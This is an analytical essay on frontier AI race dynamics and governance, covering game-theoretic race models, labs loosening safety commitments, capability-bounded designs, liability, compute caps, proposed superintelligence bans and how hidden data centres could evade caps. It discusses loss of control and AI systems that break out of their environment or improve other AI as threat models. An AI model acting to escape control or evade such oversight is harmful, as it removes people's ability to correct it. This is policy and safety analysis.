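A simplified version with two teams shows when a rule would help. It leaves out the extra cost, lets unsafe teams go 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and measures success by the prize won per round. A slower team gets nothing, and equally fast teams share the prize.

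- If the risk is below 33%, both teams do better when both are unsafe. A safety rule makes them worse off.
- Between 33% and 67%, each team gains by cutting corners whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither did. A rule helps both.
- Above 67%, neither team gains by being the first to cut corners. A rule helps mainly by assuring each team that the other will be careful.

These thresholds are much too high for frontier AI, because the risk in this race falls only on the team that takes it. A disaster that also killed bystanders would justify a rule at far lower odds. Jensen and colleagues report that Han and others later compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduced risk under some conditions, but taxes, unlike subsidies, could hold back innovation too much.

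### Why restraint by one company achieves little

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competition between frontier companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Past a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News that a firm that stays out suffers from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). But in the same model, a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down.

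In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is more pessimistic about acting alone. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff", the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make AI more capable.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
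|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving earlier than rivals | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and each month it saves improves its odds of winning. It therefore demands 33 times as much risk reduction per month of delay as labs under a common rule would. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing on research.

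Gan finds that when one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only part of the way. Whether they slow down in response to a small slowdown depends on how large the winner's prize is compared with what a surviving lab is worth whether or not it wins. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times as large and speed up if it is less. With four labs, the prize has to be more than eight times as large for rivals to slow down. So one lab's commitment to slow down may lead rivals to slow down too in an industry with two or three leaders, but may fail to do so in a more crowded one.

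If we apply Gan's formula to bounded designs, a lab whose design makes it arrive a year after two evenly matched rivals has about a 17% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are evenly matched. If the design prevents the lab from ever arriving, it has no chance. If one of the three labs switched to a harmless bounded system and the others did not, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 60%. However, Gan's labs earn nothing from customers, whereas a real bounded developer could support itself with revenue from customers without winning the prize.

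Extra safety work doesn't replace slowing down either. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the labs race harder in response, and the risk is still 54%.

### Pacing and a ceiling that moves

A more flexible limit does better. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause AI development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop AI. Both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits, but only while the more capable firm's AI is above the level that safety knowledge supports.

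The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, g a measure of how fast safety knowledge advances, and λ the effective rate of disaster when both firms race from the safe level. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer stable, because even a firm whose rival never slows down would rather pause for a while. Between these thresholds, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. With faster safety progress (g = 0.9), it runs from 0.1 to 0.2, so pacing becomes possible at much lower levels of danger.

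A firm that paces has a capability ceiling that rises as safety knowledge improves. This seems a much better model for a bounded design than a permanent stop at the human level, because the firm's profits keep growing and it gives up only the progress that nobody yet knows how to make safely. Cognitive emulation could work this way if its developers raised the limit whenever they could justify a higher one. But Conjecture's argument that societies already know how to live with human-level workers would no longer apply, and the developers would need a new safety argument for every increase.

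Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information than Armstrong and colleagues. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. When firms can see and respond to one another's progress, each has a reason to behave well. Fudenberg and Koh's version seems closer to the real industry, where companies release new models every few months and constantly adjust to one another.

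### People in an experimental race

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. In each round, paired participants chose between a safe move that advanced them one step and an unsafe move that advanced them one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

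Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how safely people played between the groups facing a maximum risk of 60% and 90%, although they had predicted that the higher risk would lead to safer play. The rival's last move predicted players' choices much better than their general attitude to risk, which didn't predict them. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their rival had done so, and players who were behind tended to choose it more often than players who were ahead.

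The evidence for an effect of being behind is shaky. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their original predictions had failed, and it was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. The evidence for an effect of the rival's last move was much stronger. People playing for small sums are also a weak guide to how companies with boards and lawyers behave. Still, if being behind affects companies in the same way, a bounded developer would be under constant pressure to drop its limits, because it would nearly always be behind a rival that had none.

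### What companies did when rivals pressed

Anthropic's conduct comes closest to what the models predict. In 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its AI models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a weaker policy. The company told reporters that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

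Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The three-team example shows the same problem. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it loosened its commitment in anticipation of pressure.

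The new policy also makes some promises depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
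- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

The promise about having a lead is very close to Armstrong and colleagues' rule that a leader can be only as safe as the size of its lead allows. The promise to match careful competitors resembles pacing. Neither covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it doesn't promise to. The first two promises also apply only to models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, to roughly double the usual pace.

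OpenAI had already made a similar change in April 2025, when it announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause is in its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. The Decoder notes the condition that overall risk must not increase, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause permits OpenAI to loosen its safeguards but does not itself loosen them. Still, rivals who read it know that OpenAI may respond to their weaker safeguards by weakening its own.

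Some safety commitments have survived competition and seem to have spread to competitors. Anthropic (2026) credits its original policy with making it develop stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 and has promised to maintain whatever others do. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, and that some companies later added similar filters for biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in describing its influence this way, but the timing supports its account. These protections were feasible at reasonable cost, whereas the commitment Anthropic gave up could have stopped it from competing, as a capability ceiling would.

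Competition may not fully explain the change. Anthropic also blamed tests that couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and security standards that no company could meet alone. A company that simply wanted to keep growing could give the same reasons. So the record shows that companies cite their rivals when they loosen commitments, but not that the rivals caused it.

### Is it really a race?

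Many people who say that nobody can stop describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that this is wrong if the danger is high enough. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, W the gain from winning safely, and D the loss if control fails. If the rival has paused, building AI is worth (1 − q)W − qD and pausing is worth nothing. Pausing is therefore better if

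q > W/(W + D).

If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is a 10% chance of losing control. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, the fear people mention most often.

That fear matters again when neither side is sure what the other will do. Suppose, as the post does, that losing is as bad as winning is good and that the two sides are evenly matched. If D is still nine times W, a side that puts q at 20% should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to pause. At 15%, it needs to be 63% sure. The argument for pausing is weaker for leaders who expect more from victory. If W is as large as D, which a leader who hopes that AI will cure ageing might believe, pausing makes sense only if q is above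 50%. Both sides also have to believe the danger is high, because a side that puts q at 2% will race whatever it expects the rival to do.

Other critics object that talk of a race helps to create one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that racing is against a country's interest because it increases several risks, its benefits may be smaller than they look, and it makes opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing leaves less time for alignment research, makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and encourages secrecy. According to Fudenberg and Koh, this secrecy makes mutual restraint harder still. The experiment also supports the critics, since players answered unsafe moves with unsafe moves.

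A country can also race when it has no real competitor. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. The Americans pressed on partly because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered before the test.

The critics are right that a race isn't inevitable, but they don't show that one company can end it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms sometimes wait too long because each hopes to learn from another's experiments. But the frontier companies of 2026 are not waiting. If each would prefer to hold back as long as the others did, as in a stag hunt, each needs good evidence that the others will, and a bounded design could supply some of it. A developer whose system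 has a capability limit that outsiders can check is easier to trust than one that only promises to be careful. Rivals would also have to know that the developer had no unbounded system hidden elsewhere.

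## Would adoption need regulation or international agreement?

Some buyers would choose a capability-bounded system without any new law because it suits their work and costs them little, but many wouldn't, because its main advantage is protecting people who have no part in the sale. Liability law could change some of those choices. Where unbounded systems are far more capable, though, bounded ones would spread widely only if governments slowed or banned the unbounded ones. According to Variengien, Conjecture was counting on governments to do this.

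### When a buyer picks the limited system

Let V be what a system is worth to its buyer over a year, P its price, and L the damages the buyer can expect to pay for harm the system does to others. With B for the bounded system and U for the unbounded one, the buyer picks the bounded system if

V_B − P_B − L_B > V_U − P_U − L_U.

Harm to other people appears here only as damages. If a system causes expected harm h and the law makes the buyer pay a share λ of it, then L = λh. If nobody can sue, λ is zero, and a buyer who cares only about money will ignore the harm, however large.

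Suppose an insurance company wants to automate its claims handling. The unbounded system is slightly better and cheaper, but each year it has a 1% chance of doing £10 million of damage to outsiders, perhaps by leaking medical records. The chance is 0.1% for the bounded system.

| | Unbounded | Bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the insurer | £500,000 | £460,000 |
| Price | £50,000 | £80,000 |
| Expected harm to others | £100,000 | £10,000 |
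| Insurer's gain with no liability | £450,000 | £380,000 |
| Insurer's gain with full liability | £350,000 | £370,000 |

Liability makes the insurer switch to the bounded product, but only if it expects to pay at least 78% of the damage. If half the victims never got compensation through the courts, it would keep the unbounded product.

Now suppose a drug company can use an unbounded system to find a medicine that nobody could have found otherwise. The system is worth £50 million a year to the company and costs £2 million. A bounded system is worth £5 million and costs £1 million. Each year, the unbounded system has a 1% chance of causing a £1 billion disaster, and the bounded one has a 0.1% chance. Under full liability, the company is still £35 million a year better off on average with the unbounded system. It would switch only if that system's chance of disaster exceeded 4.5% a year. The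 gap will widen as unbounded systems improve, because the bounded system's capabilities are capped and the damages stay the same.

Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue if everyone died. If a developer worth £500 billion runs a one-in-10,000 risk of a £10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is £1 billion but the expected payment is at most £50 million.

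### What each instrument would change

Governments have several ways to alter the buyer's choice.

| Instrument | What it changes | Does it favour bounded designs? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with safe harbours | Raises L_U, or P_U if the developer pays and passes it on | Yes, if they qualify for a safe harbour |
| Licensing | Raises P for any system that needs a licence | Only if their licence is easier to get |
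| Procurement rules | Take the unbounded system off some public buyers' lists | Yes, for those buyers |
| Compute cap | Slows the growth of V_U | Only indirectly |
| Prohibition | Takes the unbounded system off the market | Yes, if it covers every system without a justified limit |

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has the most detailed proposal for using liability. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes the heaviest liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers would pay for harm even if nobody had been careless, and a victim could claim full damages from any one of the companies responsible. Executives could face personal liability and, in the worst cases, prison. These rules would apply to companies that build or host AI, not to end users, so they would affect buyers mainly through higher prices.

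A developer could reduce its liability to the ordinary kind, under which a victim has to prove fault, by showing that its system fell into a "safe harbour". The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* list five safe harbours. A system would qualify if it used little computing power, was weak (roughly, below expert level at its intended tasks), was narrow, was passive (hardly able to act without a person), or came with a guarantee of safety.

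A cognitive emulation (CoEm) may not qualify for the safe harbour. It is meant to be general, so it isn't narrow, and if it reaches the level of a human expert it isn't weak. Leahy said a CoEm would not be an agent, which suggests it is passive. But the safe harbour requires a system to stay passive even after modest modification, and Leahy also said that running a CoEm in a loop could make it deadly. A CoEm would probably have to rely on the guarantee. Its designers did want to provide one, and legible reasoning should make a safety case easier to write. Nobody yet knows how to produce the evidence an opaque rival would need to claim the same safe harbour.

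Licensing can help or hurt adoption. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from the campaign group that Leahy joined, proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Data centres would need another if they could run more than 10^17 FLOP per second, which takes only about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies that adapt a licensed model would need a third, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable. These rules depend mostly on size, so a large legible model would need the same training licence as a large opaque one.

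Governments can use procurement to encourage adoption without banning anything. A public health service could refuse to give patient records to any system without a justified upper limit on its capabilities, which would create a market for bounded designs. Governments could also pay to develop them. In *Engineering the future*, the next chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests an "Apollo project" in which the American government would fund controllable AI, including methods for proving that an off-switch works. This would make bounded systems cheaper and better, but a hospital's decision to buy one wouldn't persuade a drug company with £44 million at stake to do the same.

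### Aguirre's case for closing the gates

Aguirre (2024) wants to stop general AI from becoming superhuman, and argues in *Close the Gates* that people would lose little by it. He says people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. He adds that some of the most useful systems are narrow and small, such as DeepMind's protein predictor AlphaFold, whose training took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. He also argues that designers can combine modest parts into a powerful whole, as people do when they form companies, and that if the parts communicate in ordinary language, people can check why each one does what it does.

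He names cognitive emulation as one design of this kind and concedes that such designs may take more work and be less powerful than one giant network. He thinks a cap on computing solves this problem by ruling out the giant network. For the buyer, a cap would keep V_U from growing far larger than V_B.

Aguirre then asks what people want from superhuman AI that they couldn't get otherwise. Cures for disease, longer lives and fusion power would be plainly good, but he expects limited AI to help scientists achieve many of these, though more slowly. Other goals, such as nanotechnology and redesigned organisms, could be as dangerous as AI itself. He regards superhuman "advice" as a polite name for machines telling people what to do. He suspects many of the people racing to build such systems mostly want power.

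This is a good argument that bounded AI has a lot of value, but "nearly all" is too strong. Webb was speaking about GPT-4, and mathematical results from 2026 suggest that stronger systems can do important things that people had failed to do for more than a century. Aguirre's better argument is that waiting is reversible. If superhuman AI turns out to be safe, people can build it later and still get most of the benefits, whereas nobody can undo a loss of control.

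### How his plan would work

Under the 2025 version of the plan, companies would report the computing they use, governments would cap it, courts would apply the liability rules, and regulators would license systems according to risk. The caps are 10^27 FLOP for everything that goes into producing a model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it.

The accounting rules close some obvious loopholes. Developers who adapt an existing model, or train a small model on the output of a large one, have to count the computing that went into the earlier model. Training on a larger model's output is a common way to make a cheap model that is nearly as good.

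Much of the enforcement would happen in the chips. Aguirre describes hardware that connects only to approved chips, which limits the size of a cluster, or that stops after a set amount of work until a regulator authorizes more. A regulator could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 km of the sender.

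The American government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, it would require them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and require chip manufacturers to build in the controls. The United States, China and any other countries that can make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Finally, the agency would receive reports directly from the hardware and could refuse permission for runs that exceeded the cap.

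The caps could disadvantage bounded designs because they apply equally to legible and opaque models, and legible models may need far more computing for the same ability. Gao and colleagues' sparse models needed at least 100 times as much. At a cap of 10^27, a design that needed 100 times the computing would be about as able as an ordinary model trained with 10^25, roughly the amount used for GPT-4. A fairer rule would give a higher cap to any system with a justified limit. Aguirre's proposal would allow this in some cases, since it lets the agency raise the cap for provably safe systems.

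The speed cap has also become much looser. Aguirre's example in 2024 was 10^16 FLOP per second, and he estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 to think at human speed. By the same estimate, the 2025 cap would let such a model think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, or let 10,000 copies work together. Aguirre accepts that a compute cap probably wouldn't prevent general AI that could disrupt a civilisation unless the cap were quite low, and he relies on liability and licensing to prevent it.

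### A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and colleagues, relies more on prohibition. It proposes the kind of policy that Leahy and Alfour take for granted when they assume in their roadmap that society won't go straight for superintelligence. Under its three-phase plan, countries would first stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build an international system stable enough to survive rivalry between states. Finally, they would develop a science of intelligence and use it to build powerful AI that people can control.

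In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said he chose 20 years partly to make himself check whether each measure would hold that long, and partly because governments are slow. During that time, developers would have to obey four main conditions: their AI must not improve other AI, break out of its environment, exceed human intelligence across general tasks, or be "unbounded".

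The rule against unbounded AI does the most to favour the designs Conjecture wanted. It would require a developer to say in advance what its system could not do. Miotti compares it to the rules for bridges, whose engineers calculate the maximum load before anyone drives across. Stating these limits is easy for a network that only examines scans for cancer. Miotti thinks it is possible for general systems too, though nobody has done it. For example, he suggests a developer could show that a model had learned no chemistry.

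Strict enforcement of this rule would take every frontier model off the market, because nobody can justify such a limit for any of them. Bounded designs would then have no general-purpose rivals, but customers would have no general-purpose system to buy until somebody built a bounded one. A looser reading would change much less. ControlAI's brief defines an unbounded AI as one without a robust argument that it *won't use* dangerous capabilities. A company could try to supply that argument by training its model to refuse dangerous requests. If that were accepted, a system would count as bounded even with no limit on what it could do. Supporters of cognitive emulation should therefore care a lot about which wording becomes law.

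The ban on AI improving AI drew the most criticism when *A Narrow Path* came out. One reader thought it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter, and wanted a version with a lower alignment tax. The plan's defenders replied that the ban covered only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than by human programmers. The reader pointed out that this includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI. The criticism is right that the ban would be a burden, and that burden has grown since 2024 as companies have come to rely on AI for their research. But the ban also addresses the main way unbounded developers could pull ahead of bounded ones.

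Regulation could also prohibit cognitive emulation. ControlAI's brief says AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, that forbids the method in Conjecture's roadmap, where a language model writes programs that extend the system.

Aguirre says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, but that it needs even more political will than his own plan, because it would put all frontier development under a single international body.

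### Bans proposed in 2026

By September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States were proposing bans on superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the bills with growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. Miotti describes three of them in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. On 8 September, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a cross-party bill that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to press for a worldwide ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation to ban it there and work towards an international ban. ControlAI has also given congressional offices a draft bill that would forbid superintelligence but allow other AI development, including for defence.

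Some lawmakers support regulation, but they are still far from a majority. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. Miotti reports that over 70 parliamentarians asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt ControlAI's UK bill, so the government evidently had not adopted it by then.

How much these bans would help bounded designs depends on the capability level at which AI becomes illegal. Let S be that level and H the bounded system's ceiling. Unbounded systems could keep improving up to S, so their lead over the bounded system could grow to S − H but no further. ControlAI's brief puts S at human intelligence across general tasks, which would leave almost no gap. But the group's website defines superintelligent AI as more powerful than any individual, company or nation. If that became the legal test,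 an unbounded system could be far better than any human expert and still be legal, and the drug company in the example would buy it.

It matters just as much who has to prove that a system is below the line. Developers of opaque models benefit if a regulator must prove that a model is superintelligent, because nobody knows those models' limits. If developers must instead prove that a model isn't superintelligent, only systems with a justified upper limit can pass. A ban on superintelligence that puts the burden of proof on developers would probably help bounded designs more than any other rule proposed in 2026.

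### Pacing, fines and a voluntary promise

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow frontier development but opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

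The waiting period would only slow unbounded systems. If a new generation normally takes six months and all work stops for 90 days, the next one arrives after nine months, so the frontier moves at two-thirds of its old speed. In practice, work would continue with older models, so the delay would be shorter. A human-level system would still fall behind, but more gradually. The power to block training could favour bounded designs if officials accepted a justified limit as evidence of safety.

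Others want a longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. Miotti objects that slowing down does nothing about the danger of extinction. This is too harsh, because safety research takes time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, whose author works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, makes this point and adds that developers need enough of it at each stage to make the next one safe. A decade would also give someone a chance to build a working CoEm, though no pacing plan requires anyone to try.

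The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. That raises the expected cost of a dangerous model, but a company that thinks it is about to win a race worth trillions may be willing to pay it. These powers favor bounded designs only if such designs make it easier to comply. Aguirre criticizes the EU's AI Act for exempting military AI and for not treating superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

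The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security would do least for adoption, because it gives buyers no reason to prefer a bounded system and developers no reason to build one. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. Sharing warnings is useful, but the signatories agreed on no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

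### Computing is easier to inspect than capability

Nearly all the plans for an international agreement limit computing power, although people are worried about capability. Computing power is easier to monitor because it needs chips, buildings and electricity, while nobody can reliably establish everything an opaque model can do. The proposed limits vary a thousandfold.

| Proposal | Training threshold | What happens above it |
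|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| ControlAI's brief | 10^25 FLOP | Licence required |
| *Close the Gates* | 10^26 FLOP | Ban |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Ban until an international body lifts the cap |

The lowest figure comes from *Taking control* (2023), which described it as about the size of ChatGPT. Developers have long since passed it.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight sets of enforcement proposals and ask where each would fail. They divide enforcement into three parts: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding undeclared sites. They expect the first to work because, in the worst case, inspectors can switch off a whole facility. They expect the second to work because few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost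 all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

The weak point is finding hidden sites. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Researchers using public sources had located the buildings that housed 15% of them and traced 15.7 million to an owner. A further 1.1 million are attributed to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of that last group are surely in ordinary commercial use, but 1% of the group would fill three sites of 10,000 chips.

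Whether such a site matters depends on the cap. The table assumes that the site's chips run at 40% of their top speed and that investigators have a 30% chance of finding it in any three-month period.

| Cap | Time a hidden site needs to break it | Chance of discovery first |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | over 99.9% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 months | 68% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 month | 11% |

The 30% figure is invented, but it shows why a high cap is much easier to enforce than a low one, because a cheater under a high cap has to stay hidden for years.

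### Better methods wear the caps down

A cap has to fall over time to stay as effective. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given level of performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same is true of general AI, regulators would have to cut the cap by 60% a year. A cap of 10^27 would have to drop to 10^25 in about five years, and the hidden site that once needed eight years to reach the cap would then reach it in a month. Chips also get cheaper, by about 30% a year on Aguirre's figures. Together, the two trends would reduce the cost of a £1 billion training run to less than £2 million in five years.

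*A Narrow Path* aims for 20 years. If the computing needed kept falling at the same rate for that long, a single gaming graphics card could do the training in an afternoon and evening. The trend surely can't continue for so long, but even a much slower one would defeat a rule that relied on counting FLOP. Miotti agrees that computing is only a stand-in for capability, so he wants several kinds of rule. In a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, he warned that within a few years superintelligence might need so few resources that monitoring would be impossible. In *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?*, Aguirre also accepts that these rules won't work forever, and that regulators will find it harder to tell limited "Tool AI" from work that could lead to AGI.

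One answer is to restrict research as well. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would ban large training runs, gather all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes general AI more capable or spreads training across many sites. People could go on using existing models. Restricting research would slow the erosion, but it is much more intrusive than restricting hardware, because research doesn't need large facilities that are easy to monitor. It might also restrict work on bounded designs, since making a CoEm more useful also makes general AI more capable. The rule would need an exception for work on systems with justified limits, and somebody would have to police that exception.

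A hidden site would also become less useful over time if regulators tracked every new chip, because its owner couldn't replace chips that failed or became outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only when a country joined the agreement. Governments therefore have a strong reason to start tracking early, even if they haven't decided on a cap.

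### Open weights and countries that cheat

A training cap does nothing about models that people can already download. Anyone with the weights of an open model can copy it, remove its safeguards with a little further training, and run it privately. Aguirre's accounting rules would count the original training, but nobody doing this would report it. A ban imposed after a dangerous model's release would come too late to contain it. However strict the rules, a bounded system would therefore have to compete with the best open model released before they took effect, at least for buyers willing to break the law.

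Miotti would stop the spread of weights for sufficiently powerful models. He argues that this protects privacy in the long run, because if anyone could run a system capable of causing a catastrophe at home, governments would have to watch every home. The argument is reasonable for such systems, but it gives little reason to restrict weaker ones.

A country might also refuse to join, or join and cheat. Miotti's answer has changed somewhat. In 2024 he proposed an international agency with inspectors. In September 2026 he said that a ban did not require a global regulator, only a coalition of strong countries that forbade superintelligence at home and stopped anyone else from building it. They could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation, and much of their leverage would come from controlling the supply of chips.

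This might well work against a small country that needs to import its chips. China is a harder case because it makes its own, though fewer and less efficient ones. A coalition without China would also be trying to coerce one of the two leading AI powers. Aguirre thinks that the United States and China must each decide independently that superintelligence is against their interest. The race models support this view, since restraint is much easier to keep up when each side believes the danger is high and can see what the other is doing. A national law could come first, but unless other countries followed, developers could move abroad.

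### Have countries ever held back before?

Supporters of restraint reply that governments have given up powerful technologies before. Aguirre's examples include human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, and advanced biological weapons. Cloning is the most encouraging example because no country has developed a human cloning industry, even though scientists have cloned many other mammals since the 1990s and the work doesn't require large facilities.

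In the other cases, the rules were broken. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, working in a small laboratory, broke the norm against germ-line editing. In 2018 he announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. A cap on AI would have to survive violations by small laboratories and by large states, and a single violation might be enough to defeat it.

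Miotti prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. Nuclear inspectors also count a scarce material, as chip inspectors would. But the number of nuclear-armed states has grown from one to nine, so the record supports managing a dangerous technology more strongly than it supports preventing it.

Aguirre notes that great powers have often chosen not to develop a technology, but that others have a poor record of preventing them from developing one they badly want. Unlike human cloning, superhuman AI seems to offer governments wealth and military power, so the precedents for restraint apply only if leaders come to believe that it would take power away from them.

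### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Critics suspect that large AI companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. People who are ahead have a reason to favor rules that stop others from catching up.

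The objection is strongest against licensing. If a licence costs £20 million in legal and technical work, a company with revenue of £10 billion can easily afford it, but one of Conjecture's size can't. Bounded designs are more likely to come from small companies than from the leaders, so a badly written licensing law could keep them off the market. Exempting small models would help, as would reducing the paperwork for any system with a justified limit.

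The objection is weaker against a cap or a waiting period, because those mainly restrict the leading companies. Aguirre argues that a cap would reduce the advantage of the largest companies, since only they can afford the largest training runs, and would push them to improve and specialise smaller systems. That seems right about competition between companies. But *A Narrow Path* would replace several competing laboratories with one international institution, and whoever controlled it would have a great deal of power. When asked about the danger of authoritarian control, Miotti answered that people aren't allowed to build nuclear weapons in their back gardens either, and few call that tyranny. The comparison works if the caps affect only a small number of data centres, but it would stop working if they had to be lowered until they covered ordinary computers.

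### The benefits people would give up

A ban would also harm the people whom a superhuman system would have cured. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback, but he argues that faster cures would be of little use if AI led to war or the collapse of society.

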